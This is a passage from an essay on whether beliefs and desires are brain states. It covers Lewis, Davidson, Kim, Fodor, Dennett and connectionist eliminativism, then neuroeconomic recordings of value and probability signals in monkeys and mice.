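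These weights matter in a more extreme version of the monk's case. Elliott can credit a human monk with beliefs because the same kind of state guides choices in a typical person. But suppose a whole species never wanted anything, but still responded to evidence and drew conclusions from it. If responding to evidence and supporting inferences have weights of 2 and 1 respectively, the species' states score only 3 and are not beliefs. If all three roles have a weight of 2, the same states score 4 and may qualify. The example of the child supports giving more weight to action than to evidence, but children belong to a species that has desires, so the example is weak evidence about a species without them.

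## Whether the behavioural definition identifies beliefs with brain states

A definition by causal role describes what a belief does, but not what kind of thing does it. In a human being that thing is presumably in the brain, which suggests a short argument for identity:

1. The belief that it will rain is whatever state plays a certain causal role. Dark clouds tend to produce it, and together with a wish to stay dry it tends to make a person take an umbrella.
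2. In the woman with the umbrella, a particular neural state plays this role.
3. In her, therefore, that neural state is the belief that it will rain.

Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, compared this reasoning to taking apart a combination lock. We call the lock unlocked when it is in the state that setting the right combination typically causes and that typically lets the lock open when pulled. Inside is a row of slotted discs, and we find that the state with these causes and effects is the alignment of the slots. It follows from the definition and this discovery that, for this lock, being unlocked is having the slots aligned, so we do not have to add the identity as a further hypothesis.

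Lewis limited his 1966 argument to experiences such as pain and later extended it to beliefs. Much of the account of belief's causal role comes from Frank Ramsey. In *Materialism, Then and Now*, Godfrey-Smith (2020) credits Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" with a clear view of how people's actions stem from what they want, given what they believe, and of how to model this rigorously. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain that Lewis regarded decision theory as a systematic statement of the core of our common-sense theory of persons.

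### Ramsey's device for defining theoretical terms

The first step seems circular, because the role of the belief mentions a desire, and the role of the desire would have to mention the belief. Lewis avoided the circularity with another of Ramsey's ideas. In his 1929 paper "Theories", Ramsey showed how to state what a scientific theory implies about familiar things without using the theory's new terms.

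In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) explained the device with a detective story. A detective tells a group of guests that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but they can follow the story because it specifies three roles, and "X", "Y" and "Z" name whoever filled them. If the guests learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

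We can treat the umbrella in the same way. Here is a very small theory with two new terms, *B* and *D*:

- Dark clouds tend to cause *B*.
- A recent soaking tends to cause *D*.
- *B* and *D* together tend to make a person take an umbrella.

To form the theory's Ramsey sentence, we replace the new terms with variables: there are states *x* and *y* such that dark clouds tend to cause *x*, a recent soaking tends to cause *y*, and *x* and *y* together tend to make a person take an umbrella. This sentence does not mention belief or desire, but it has the same consequences for clouds, soakings and umbrellas as the original theory. Lewis then defined *B* as the first and *D* as the second member of the only pair of states that fits the description. In general, if T[*t*] is a theory and *t* stands for all its new terms, then

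Ramsey sentence: there is an *x* such that T[*x*]

definition: *t* = the one and only *x* such that T[*x*]

The definition introduces belief and desire together, so neither has to be defined first. If physiologists found that two neural states, *N*₁ and *N*₂, were the only pair that fitted the definition, it would follow logically that *B* is *N*₁ and *D* is *N*₂.

The theory Lewis had in mind was common-sense psychology. He proposed collecting the platitudes everyone knows about how mental states, stimuli and bodily responses cause one another. Most of these had to be true, but not all, just as the detective's story could still identify the murderers if it got the time of one event wrong. If no states came close to fitting the platitudes, words such as "belief" would name nothing.

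Lewis defined a state by its *typical* causes and effects, so someone can be in the state without showing it. His example was a person whose total paralysis will last for life. His definition therefore improves on behaviourism in the cases from the previous section. In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis added that he had earlier posed the problem of interpretation in an "unduly individualistic" way, by asking about a single person called Karl. On Lewis's approach, a state of Karl's can be a belief because of what it typically does in others of his kind.

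The second step of the argument is the factual claim that neural states play the roles that define beliefs, and Lewis supported it only indirectly. He assumed that physics can in principle explain every physical event. The movement of a hand towards an umbrella is a physical event, so a belief that was not physical would have no part in explaining it. The definition requires a belief to have such effects, so a belief must be physical, and neural states were the only plausible candidates Lewis could think of. He admitted that nobody was close to showing that they do play these roles.

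This is a good reason to think that something physical in the woman plays the role of her belief. It does not show that she has separate neural states for the belief about rain and the belief that her train is late, or that her brother has the same neural state when he expects rain.

### Whether different brains can share a belief

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the best-known objection to type identity in 1967. He pointed out that an octopus can presumably be hungry, although its nervous system is very unlike a mammal's. If hunger were identical with one kind of brain state, every hungry creature would have to be in that kind of state. The theory would be false if mammals and octopuses shared even one psychological state that had a different physical basis in each. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realization.

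Lewis answered by restricting the identity. He accepted that different neural states might play the same role in different organisms, and said that one could identify a mental state with a neural state either in general or only within a given species or person. Hunger could then be one neural state in humans and another in octopuses, much as the winning lottery number differs from week to week.

This answer preserves the conclusion of the numbered argument, which concerned only one woman, but not the unrestricted claim that everyone who believes it will rain is in the same kind of brain state. How far that claim holds depends on how similar human brains are, and they are probably less alike in their beliefs than in their hunger. Evolution may have given all humans much the same machinery for hunger, but people learn about trains and weather at different times and from different experiences.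 If the state that plays the role differs from person to person, a neuroscientist who had found it in the woman would have to search again in her brother's brain. If it also changes within one person as she learns, little of type identity remains, even though each instance of the belief is still a brain state.

Another response is to identify the belief with the property that the octopus and the human share, that of being in some state or other that plays the role. A functionalist who takes this view would say that a neural state realizes a belief but is not identical with it. Lewis used the colour of his socks to distinguish this shared property from the state that plays the role. Blue is the colour of his socks, but calling something blue does not mean saying that it is the colour of his socks. Similarly, a neural state might be pain even though "being in pain" does not mean being in that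 neural state.

The two sides could therefore agree about everything in the brain and still disagree about what the word "belief" names. Lewis's choice makes it easier to understand how a belief moves a hand, because the belief is the state that causes the movement, while Putnam's makes it easier to say that creatures with different brains believe the same thing. Neither choice supports identifying a belief with a single type of brain state across species.

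### Davidson's identity without laws

Davidson argued for identity without trying to match mental states to causal roles. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, started from three principles:

- **Causal interaction:** At least some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them.
- **Causation by law:** Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them.
- **Anomalism of the mental:** No strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

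A strict law is as precise and free of exceptions as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that the principles seem to conflict because the first two imply that strict laws cover interactions between mental and physical events, while the third implies that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical.

Davidson removed the conflict by distinguishing events from the ways we describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ice that forms on a road and makes a car skid. There is no strict law about ice on roads and skidding cars, but the same two events can also be described in the language of physics, and a strict law may connect them under those descriptions.

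Suppose the woman notices dark clouds, and this causes her hand to move towards the umbrella. By the second principle, a strict law covers the two events. By the third, the law cannot describe her noticing in mental terms, so it must use physical terms. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so her noticing the clouds is a physical event. We can know this without knowing which physical event it is.

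This is token identity, and Davidson argued for it from the absence of laws linking mental and physical kinds. Earlier philosophers had generally assumed that only the discovery of such laws could justify an identity theory. His argument depends heavily on the second principle, which critics thought he had assumed without defending. He tried to answer them in "Laws and Cause" (1995).

The argument also has a more basic limitation for a theory of belief. Davidson wrote that it concerned individual events and did not cover states, if states are something different. Noticing a cloud and changing one's mind are events, but the woman may believe for forty years that umbrellas keep off rain, and this belief is more naturally a state. It would be odd if acquiring the belief were a physical event and having it were not a physical state, but ruling this out requires a further argument. Davidson's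 argument directly supports token identity only for mental events that have physical causes or effects.

### Norms, holism and sunburn

Davidson gave three reasons for thinking that kinds of belief do not match kinds of physical state. The first comes from the standards of rationality that an interpreter uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the sort of law he rejected, a "bridge law" under which a person is in a certain mental state if and only if she is in a certain physical state.

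Suppose neuroscientists announce a strict law that people believe it will rain if and only if they are in neural state *N*. They then find *N* in a woman who is hanging out her washing, says the day will stay dry, and would gladly bet on it. If they insist that she expects rain, they are no longer attributing beliefs in a way that makes sense of what she says and does, and Davidson would say they have changed the subject. If they accept that she does not expect rain, the law has an exception and so is not strict.

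Lewis and Davidson would probably disagree about this woman. If *N* is the state that typically plays the role of expecting rain in human beings, then on Lewis's theory she expects rain, but the state isn't having its usual effects. Davidson would judge by how she thinks and acts as a whole. Lewis's theory is better if we want to allow for beliefs that never show, like those of the king's subjects. Davidson's answer is more natural if nothing in her thoughts or behaviour suggests that she expects rain, because then the only reason to say she does is that a similar state plays that role in other people.

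The thought experiment does not show that any such woman will ever exist. Davidson's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because strict laws are rare outside physics. There are none about skidding cars, for example, yet physical scientists study skids without difficulty. Davidson accepted that if one kind of mental event has usually accompanied one kind of physical event, we often have good reason to expect it to do so again. So he could accept that brain recordings might predict a person's choices most of the time. He denied only that anyone could refine the correlation into an exact law while still using the vocabulary of belief and desire.

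His second reason is holism, the view that an interpreter has to assign a person's beliefs together. But Davidson conceded that holism by itself is no obstacle to science, since an object has a weight or a location only in relation to other objects. Holism is also compatible with Lewis's account, which defines all the mental states together. It counts against finding a belief by looking at one neural state in isolation, but not against identifying a whole system of beliefs with a state of the brain.

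The third reason is that what a thought is about depends partly on its causal history. Davidson compared this with sunburn. Two patches of skin could be exactly alike, yet only one would be sunburnt if the sun had caused the condition of only that one. Similarly, two people could be alike in every relevant way inside the skin, yet only one could be thinking of our moon if the other had never had any dealings with it.

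It follows that believing something about the moon cannot be a kind of brain state, if we classify brain states only by what happens inside the head. But this does not refute token identity. A case of sunburn is a state of someone's skin, even though it counts as sunburn only because of how it came about. Likewise, one person's belief about the moon could be a state of her brain that counts as a belief about the moon because of her past.

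Lewis would reply that the two people do share beliefs of a more basic kind. Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, describe his view that part of the content of a belief is "narrow", meaning it does not depend on which external things the believer has encountered. Suppose the rain on a distant planet is a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. A man there and his double on Earth could both believe that the stuff they have heard called "water" falls from clouds. Margolis and Laurence answer that the two men might share only a disposition, in that each would have had the other's beliefs if he had lived in the other's surroundings.

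Anyone who defines belief by choice has reason to side with Lewis here. Two people who are physically alike are disposed to make the same bodily movements, so they would point at the same places on a list of gambles. If we describe their choices only by these movements, we cannot tell that one is betting on our moon and the other on a different moon. To capture the difference, we would have to describe the choices by the objects they concern, and the definition would then depend on more than the brain and the movements it causes.

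### Whether beliefs do any causal work

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued in "The Myth of Nonreductive Materialism" (1989) that mental properties have no causal role in Davidson's theory. In that theory, the woman's noticing causes her hand to move because the two events fall under a physical law. It seems to make no difference that the first event is also mental. Kim claimed that one could reassign mental properties to events at random, or remove them from the world, without changing any causal relation.

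The philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a soprano illustrates the worry. Her high notes shatter a glass, but the glass would have broken even if the words she sang had meant something else or nothing at all. An opponent of Davidson can say that what a person believes is just as irrelevant to how her body moves.

Davidson replied in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that causation is a relation between events and holds no matter how we describe them. He remarked that naming the American invasion of Panama "Operation Just Cause" did not change its consequences. If the woman's noticing is a neural event and that event moves her hand, then her noticing moves her hand. On his view, it makes no sense to ask whether the event moved her hand *as* a mental event or *as* a physical one.

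This answers the charge that mental *events* are idle, but Kim was asking about mental *properties*. Davidson also replied that mental properties depend, or supervene, on physical ones. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, illustrates supervenience with a picture made from a grid of light and dark spots. The picture cannot change unless at least one spot changes. If beliefs depend on physical facts in this way, no one can reassign them at random without changing anything physical. A woman who did not expect rain would have differed physically in some way, and that difference might have kept her hand still.

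Kim thought this dependence too weak to show that the belief explains the movement. The point about the moon supports him, because if two people have brains that are exactly alike but different histories, the physical difference between their thoughts lies in the past and does not affect what their brains do next. Davidson can still say that each thought causes a movement, but the feature that makes one of them a thought about our moon plays no part now in causing the movement.

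Lewis can answer more easily because he defines belief by its causal role. A state counts as a belief because states of that kind typically combine with desires to produce behaviour. But he must then find kinds of physical state that do this regularly, which Davidson's token identity did not require.

### What a credence function could be

The numbered argument was about one belief, but decision theory assigns Nora a credence function, which gives a credence to every proposition she can consider. It is not obvious what in her brain could be identical with this function.

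Nora cannot have a separate neural state for every proposition, with a strength that corresponds to her credence, because there are too many propositions. Suppose that she considers only ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the train is late and whether it is raining. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of answers. Each proposition about these questions corresponds to the set of combinations in which it is true, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ propositions. This is more than 10³⁰⁸, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

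Her brain could store far fewer credences by keeping only one for each of the 1,024 combinations, since her credence in any proposition is the sum of her credences in the combinations that make it true. If she treated the ten questions as independent, ten numbers would be enough. Either way, most of her credences would have no state of their own, though one could work them out from the state of the whole system.

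In 1972 Lewis suggested that there is only one state of belief, which relates people to propositions as temperature relates objects to numbers. He later treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the inner state that has content, and left open whether it divides into smaller parts with contents of their own. On this view, we identify Nora's credences and utilities together with the brain state that produces her choices and changes with her evidence.

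Davidson compared beliefs with the length of a stick. He wrote that attitudes are simply states, which do not need objects before the mind, just as sticks do not need numbers to have a certain length. So Nora's brain does not have to contain the proposition that the train is late or the number 0.25.

Davidson's comparison shows that we cannot infer inner sentences from the grammar of "Nora believes that the train is late", but it leaves open whether there are any. A digital thermometer does contain a numeral for the temperature it measures, and we find this out by opening it. Whether a brain is more like a stick or a digital thermometer is a factual question.

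Identifying credences with the whole state also raises again the problem of choosing between the sober and hopeful descriptions of Ivo. If the role of a credence function were only to produce preferences, one state of Ivo's brain would play the role of both the sober and the hopeful credence functions, as the primacy of practical reason implies. Anyone who thinks that Ivo really has one set of credences has to add something to the role, such as how the state responds to evidence or affects what he says. Discovering the brain state would not settle which description of it was correct.

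### Sentences, maps and patterns

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the brain is more like the digital thermometer. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that people think in an inner code with words and grammar. On this view, to believe that the train is late is to have an inner sentence with that meaning, stored in a way that lets it guide inference and action. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he supported this by noting that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we should expect if both thoughts are built from the same parts.

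Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defended a related view in "Against Dispositionalism" (2018). They argued mainly against Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that believing something means having enough of the dispositions that people associate with that belief. In their view, a belief is a relation to a structured representation in the mind, and psychologists can discover what makes the relation one of *believing* by studying how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. For example, Mandelbaum has argued that people at first believe any idea they entertain, and need effort to reject it. If he is right, this is a fact about belief that nobody could infer from a person's ranking of gambles.

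A stored representation would give Nora a single state behind many different choices, which the lookup table lacked. The theory also fits well with token identity, since each stored sentence would be a physical state of her brain. But it does not require different people to store the same sentence in the same neural form, just as two computers can store the same file differently. As Margolis and Laurence point out, inner sentences could help explain how the brain implements the states of common-sense psychology.

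Beliefs may be structured like a map instead of a set of inner sentences. Lewis took up Frank Ramsey's description of beliefs as a map by which we steer. A map of California shows that San Francisco is north of Los Angeles, but no part of it shows only this, because any part that includes both cities also shows how far apart they are. If beliefs are like a map, the whole represents many things without a separate piece for each.

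Margolis and Laurence object that people do have thoughts with just one such content, and that a map has no obvious way to represent some other thoughts, such as the belief that sugar would dissolve if someone put it in the coffee. Credences add another difficulty, because an ordinary map shows the bridge as either open or closed. To represent Nora's 75% confidence that it is open, we would need something like a collection of maps with different weights. These are good objections to taking the comparison literally, but they do not show that every state without sentence-like parts would have the same limits.

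The American philosopher Daniel Dennett went further than Lewis and questioned whether beliefs have to be inner states. He described a programmer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This described the program's play usefully and accurately, but no line of code stated or implied such a rule. The tendency came from many parts of the program working together. Dennett thought many human beliefs were like this.

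In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs are real, because someone who ignored them would lose the ability to predict quickly and reliably. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson instead describe him as holding that we project beliefs onto what is fundamentally a physical system. Each move the chess program makes is a physical event with physical causes, so Dennett's view is compatible with Davidson's token identity of events, but it undermines the stronger claim that each belief is a separate inner state. It also makes it harder to explain why the lookup table does not have Nora's beliefs, since the table contains her pattern of choices too. Fodor and Lewis can point to how she produces the choices, but Dennett would have to appeal to something beyond their pattern.

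### Networks without separate beliefs

In 1990 William Ramsey (a different philosopher from Frank Ramsey), Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that there may be no beliefs. They claimed that common-sense psychology treats beliefs as separate states, so that a person can gain or lose one at a time and can act on one while another plays no part. In their example, Alice has two reasons to go to her office: she wants to talk to her research assistant and to deal with her e-mail. We think it makes sense to say that she went for the first reason and not the second.

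They then trained a small artificial neural network to sort sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", into true and false. It had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. The network stored the information in the strengths of the connections between units, and no connection or group of connections held a particular statement. They trained a second network on the same statements and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its connection strengths differed from the first network's throughout, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the extra statement.

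They argued that in such a network it makes no sense to ask whether the information about dogs caused an answer and the information about fish did not, because all of the information is involved every time. If human memory works like this, then nothing in the brain matches what common-sense psychology says about beliefs, and we should conclude that there are no beliefs.

One reply is that the network's belief that fish have eggs could be the particular pattern of activity that occurs when it processes "Fish have eggs". William Ramsey and his colleagues answered that such patterns are too brief to be beliefs, which last. This is a fair answer about stored beliefs, but it matters less for Davidson, whose argument concerned events. Alice's remembering her e-mail as she leaves could be a neural event even if her long-term memory had no separate place for it.

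Lewis could reply differently. He required only that a state fit common-sense psychology well enough, and he did not insist that a system of beliefs divide into parts. If the whole state of Alice's memory changed with her evidence and guided her choices roughly as it should, he could identify that state with her whole system of beliefs. The argument would then count against each belief having its own neural state, but it would not show that Alice had no beliefs.

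Lewis and Davidson would still have to explain how someone can act for one reason and not another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that when someone has several reasons and acts on one, that reason is the one that caused the action. We could try to identify Alice's reason by asking whether she would have stayed at home if she had thought her assistant was away, but this test fails if she would then have gone for the e-mail. It is also unclear which change to her brain we should imagine, because removing one piece of information from a network like the 1990 one could alter every connection. Both problems would be easier to solve if her brain kept the two beliefs separate, but a toy network with twenty-one units provides little evidence about whether it does.

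## What recordings from the brain show about value and probability

Lewis argued for identity on the assumption that neural states play the roles of belief and desire, but he admitted that nobody was close to showing this. Neuroscientists have since looked for something simpler by recording from animals' brains as they make choices. They search for activity that rises with how much an animal wants an outcome or how likely it thinks the outcome is. To play the role Ramsey described, this activity would have to help produce the choices as well as vary with them.

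Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher reported an early candidate for a neural state that tracks value and probability in 1999. They recorded from single neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region that is active before eye movements, while monkeys looked towards one of two lights to earn a drink. The neurons fired faster before a movement that would earn a larger drink, and also before one that was more likely to earn a drink. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) dates the start of neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices, to this experiment.

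Recordings from neurons like these do not solve the umbrella problem. A larger prize and a better chance of winning it both raise expected utility, so a neuron that fires faster for either may be responding to expected utility rather than to value or probability alone. One way to isolate value is to offer outcomes that are certain.

### Comparing firing rates with an exchange rate

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts. The researchers recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. A monkey cannot say how much it values each juice, so they inferred this from its choices.

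Suppose that a monkey prefers juice A to juice B, drop for drop. The experimenters offer it different amounts of each, count how often it takes B, and fit a curve to the results. The version that Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) used in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* is, without its extra terms for the order of the offers,

probability of choosing B = Φ(*a*₀ + *a*₁ × log(*q*B / *q*A))

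Here *q*A and *q*B are the amounts on offer, and Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 1/2. The constants *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the ones that fit the monkey's choices best. The monkey is indifferent when the sum in brackets is 0, which happens when *q*B / *q*A equals

ρ = exp(−*a*₀ / *a*₁)

If *a*₀ is −2.8 and *a*₁ is 2, then ρ is exp(1.4), or about 4.1, so one drop of A is worth about 4.1 drops of B. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad give the same rate for one pair of juices. On this curve, the monkey will take two drops of B over one of A about 8% of the time, four drops 49% of the time and eight drops 91% of the time. A larger *a*₁ would mean more consistent choices.

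The experimenters can compare this rate with a cell's activity. If a drop of B counts as 1 unit of value, a drop of A counts as 4.1. Suppose a cell fires 13 times a second when the monkey chooses one drop of A and 21 times a second when it chooses two. If the cell's firing rate depends on the value of the chosen juice, it should fire about 13 times a second for four drops of B and about 21 for eight. If the rate depended on volume instead, the cell would fire at the same rate for one drop of B as for one drop of A.

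Many cells passed tests of this kind. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, studies with this task have found three groups of cells. The activity of one group varies with the value of one of the offers, that of another with the value of the chosen offer, and that of the third with which juice the monkey chooses. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also found that the value signals did not depend on which side of the screen each juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved. This makes them better candidates for desire than signals tied to a particular eye movement.

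But the exchange rate measures less than Ramsey's scale does. It shows that four drops of B are about as good as one drop of A, but not whether four drops of B are twice as good as two. The comparison with firing rates treats value as proportional to volume, but the monkey would be indifferent at the same amounts if its utility rose with the square root of the volume. Ramsey used gambles to compare differences in value, whereas the monkey chose between amounts it was certain to receive.

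The experimenters first computed value from the monkey's choices, and then picked out the cells whose firing matched it. A cell's firing alone doesn't show whether it signals value, thirst or the colour of a square on the screen. If the same monkey later came to value a drop of A at only two drops of B, the experimenters would expect a value cell's firing to change with the monkey's choices, and would doubt that the cell signalled value if it didn't.

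### Changing a choice with an electric current

Brain activity that matches an animal's choices need not cause them. Padoa-Schioppa made this point about his own discovery in Bhandari's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (2020), saying that value signals could also guide learning, emotion, attention or movement. He and his colleagues therefore stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of three monkeys while the monkeys chose between juices.

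In one experiment, two monkeys saw the offers one after the other. A strong current during the first offer made them more likely to choose the second (29 sessions). A strong current during the second offer made them more likely to choose the first and made their choices more erratic (25 sessions). Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the current disrupted the valuation of whichever offer was on the screen.

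In their other experiment, they tried to raise values instead of disrupting them. The cells for the two juices lie mixed together, so an electrode cannot stimulate one group alone. But each group adjusts its firing to the range of values on offer in a session. Suppose that offers of A range from 0 to 4 units of value, offers of B range from 0 to 8, and each group's firing rate rises from 0 to 20 across its range. A current that adds 2 to both rates then has the same effect as adding 0.4 units to the value of A and 0.8 to the value of B. A monkey that was undecided between offers worth 3 units each should now prefer B.

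Across 97 sessions with two monkeys, a weak current shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range of values, and the shift was larger when the ranges differed more. The monkeys also responded faster, as they normally did when the juice they chose was worth more to them.

This result is much stronger evidence than a correlation. It is hard to see why the current would have favoured the juice with the wider range if it had merely confused the monkeys or drawn their attention to the screen. So the activity seems to play at least part of the role Ramsey gave to value. But the experimenters could not compare the two ranges without the exchange rate, so they still needed it to predict which juice the current would favour.

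Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results about how much choices depend on the orbitofrontal cortex. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues switched off the middle part of this region in rats without changing their choices. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. But when Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues switched off an outer part in mice, in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), the amount of one juice the mice would accept in place of another changed erratically. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), Gore, Hernandez and colleagues found that rats' choices depended on both this region and part of the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. The tasks differed, so the brain may value options in more than one place, or may value them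 only when a task requires it.

### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv doubt that brains usually compute values. A value, in their sense, is a single number for how much an option is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and does not depend on what else is available. They accept that a brain could compute such numbers when it needs to, but they think it makes most choices in other ways. Someone looking for a flat might compare rents first and consider room size only if the rents are similar, without ever giving a flat an overall score.

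An animal could also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some learning methods strengthen the tendency to take an action when it turns out better than expected and weaken it when it turns out worse. Hayden and Niv point out that an animal learning this way may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always chooses one of the best actions, but you can't tell from these strengths that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

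This case resembles the table of choices between gambles but is more realistic. Someone who watched the animal choose among these four actions could describe it as maximizing value, but its choices would come from strengths that contain almost no information about value. The difference between choosing this way and choosing by value should show when the options appear in new combinations. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. When they later chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to choose the one from the losing pair. They seem to have learned which option to pick within each pair rather than what each was worth.

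Hayden and Niv think the recordings fit this alternative too. In a 1999 study of monkeys by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the other reward on offer was better, and strongly to the same reward when the other was worse. These cells seem to register a preference between the two rewards. By contrast, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found that the value signals for a juice stayed the same when it was paired with a different juice. Hayden and Niv reply that most other findings support the view that such signals depend on the other options. They add that when there are only a few options, cells that merely identify each option could look like value cells by chance.

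They propose a better test, using the fact that values should add up. If cells encode value, two pictures that each signal 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one picture that signals 0.2 ml, even if the monkey has never seen the two pictures together. They knew of no experiment in which this had been tried.

They also describe what they call "the neuroeconomic relativity problem", which they think no experiment can solve. To show that a neuron follows value rather than preference, we would need a case where the two differ and the neuron's activity matches value. But we know an animal's values only from its preferences, so we have no independent way to recognize such a case.

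It is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to discover what an animal values without relying on its behaviour, but less serious for Lewis, who would expect to recognize mental states partly by their effects on behaviour. Lewis has a bigger problem if choices come from learned habits, because then there may be nothing in the brain that plays the role of value.

### Mindless and mindful economics

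Economists had already debated whether they could learn anything about preferences from brain data. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that they could not, because only choices can test an economic theory. A commentary on Econlib (2006) agreed that findings in one field cannot contradict another field with a different subject, but objected that Gul and Pesendorfer treated economics as separate almost by definition.

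The neuroeconomist Colin Camerer makes a similar objection in *The case for mindful economics*. He says that nobody can argue with a definition, and asks instead whether measuring the brain helps economists predict choices. Gul and Pesendorfer had written that Camerer and his co-authors had no example of brain imaging that revealed a parameter of choice, such as a person's aversion to risk. Camerer answered with a study of ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds that people show when betting on Ellsberg's urn.

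In that study, Camerer and his colleagues estimated each person's aversion to ambiguity from their choices. People who were less averse had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. The researchers extended this trend to zero activity and predicted that patients with damage there would have a value of 0.85 on their scale. When the researchers later tested such patients, the patients' choices gave a value of 0.82.

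The result answers the challenge, though it is a single close match and relies on extending a trend beyond the healthy subjects in whom it was found. It does not show that preferences are something other than dispositions to choose, because the parameter is defined in terms of choices and the researchers tested their prediction against further choices. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept the prediction and still say that the theory is about what people choose.

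Camerer makes a stronger point about theories that fit the same choices. He counts about a dozen that explain the basic pattern in Ellsberg's experiment, and suggests taking more seriously the ones that also fit what we know about the brain. Brain evidence could likewise help us choose between the sober and hopeful descriptions of Ivo. If researchers found a signal that followed his confidence in cases where other evidence showed how confident he was, they could look at that signal when he thinks about the post. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already needs evidence other than choices, because parts of its theories have content that no choice procedure could reveal.

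### Signals for probability

A neural signal of probability would have to play the role of a credence. Gold and Shadlen (2001) proposed that the brain decides between two alternatives by adding up the logarithms of likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence would be if one alternative were true than if the other were. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so the logarithms add, and a neuron could keep a running total by firing faster or slower.

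Tianming Yang and Michael Shadlen tested this idea in 2007 with two monkeys, who saw four shapes in turn and then chose a red or a green target. The shapes determined how likely each target was to bring a reward. If both targets are equally likely at first and the shapes multiply the odds on red by 4, 2, 1/2 and 2, the odds become 8 to 1, and the probability that red brings the reward is 8/9. The running total in base-2 logarithms is 2, 3, 2 and then 3. The monkeys learned to combine the shapes, and neurons in their parietal cortex changed their firing as each shape added or subtracted evidence for one target.

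This looks very much like a belief being revised, but the neurons might instead have tracked the red target's expected utility, because in this task the target was worth more to the monkey whenever it was more likely to bring a reward. To separate the two, the experimenters would have to change the size of the reward while keeping its probability the same.

Researchers have also looked for neural signs of an animal's uncertainty about what it sees. In 2020 Edgar Walker and colleagues recorded groups of neurons in the visual cortex of two monkeys while the monkeys sorted tilted patterns into two categories. For each trial, they calculated how probable the recorded activity would have been for every possible angle. This gave a curve that was narrower when the activity indicated the angle more precisely. The whole curve predicted the monkeys' decisions better than a single best estimate of the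 angle did, even among trials where the true angle was the same. So the monkeys seem to have used information about how uncertain they were.

The calculation relies on one of several theories of how neurons represent uncertainty. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) explains an influential theory from 2006, in which the variability of neural responses, which looks like noise, is part of how a population of neurons encodes a probability distribution. According to *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, researchers debate which aspect of neural activity represents uncertainty. Extracting a curve from neural activity therefore does not show that the brain stores the curve in that form.

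The broadest search so far covered 242 regions of the mouse brain. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, analysed 139 mice that turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right. The probability that it appeared on the right was either 0.2 or 0.8, and switched between the two without warning after 20 to 100 trials. On some trials the pattern was invisible, so the mice could rely only on their expectations. They were right on 58.7% of these trials, compared with 61.1% for a simulated observer that estimated the probability as well as possible and chose each side with the probability it had estimated.

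The researchers tried to predict that ideal estimate from brain activity just before each pattern appeared. They succeeded in 73 of the 242 regions, or 58 when they combined two kinds of recording and applied a stricter statistical test. These included regions for vision and movement as well as regions usually associated with decisions. In one session, the activity of 160 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex accounted for 28% of the variation in the estimate, after correction for chance. The mice's posture also partly reflected what they expected, but the neurons predicted the part of the estimate that video of the mice did not.

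A weighted average of the mice's own recent choices, going back five or six trials, explained both their behaviour and the neural activity better than the ideal estimate did, so the mice were not calculating that estimate. This makes the signal look more like a habit than an opinion about where the pattern will appear. But a habit of turning the wheel one way should have affected every trial equally, whereas the mice's expectations mattered most when the pattern was invisible and hardly at all when it was clear. A rational observer also relies less on expectations when the evidence is strong.

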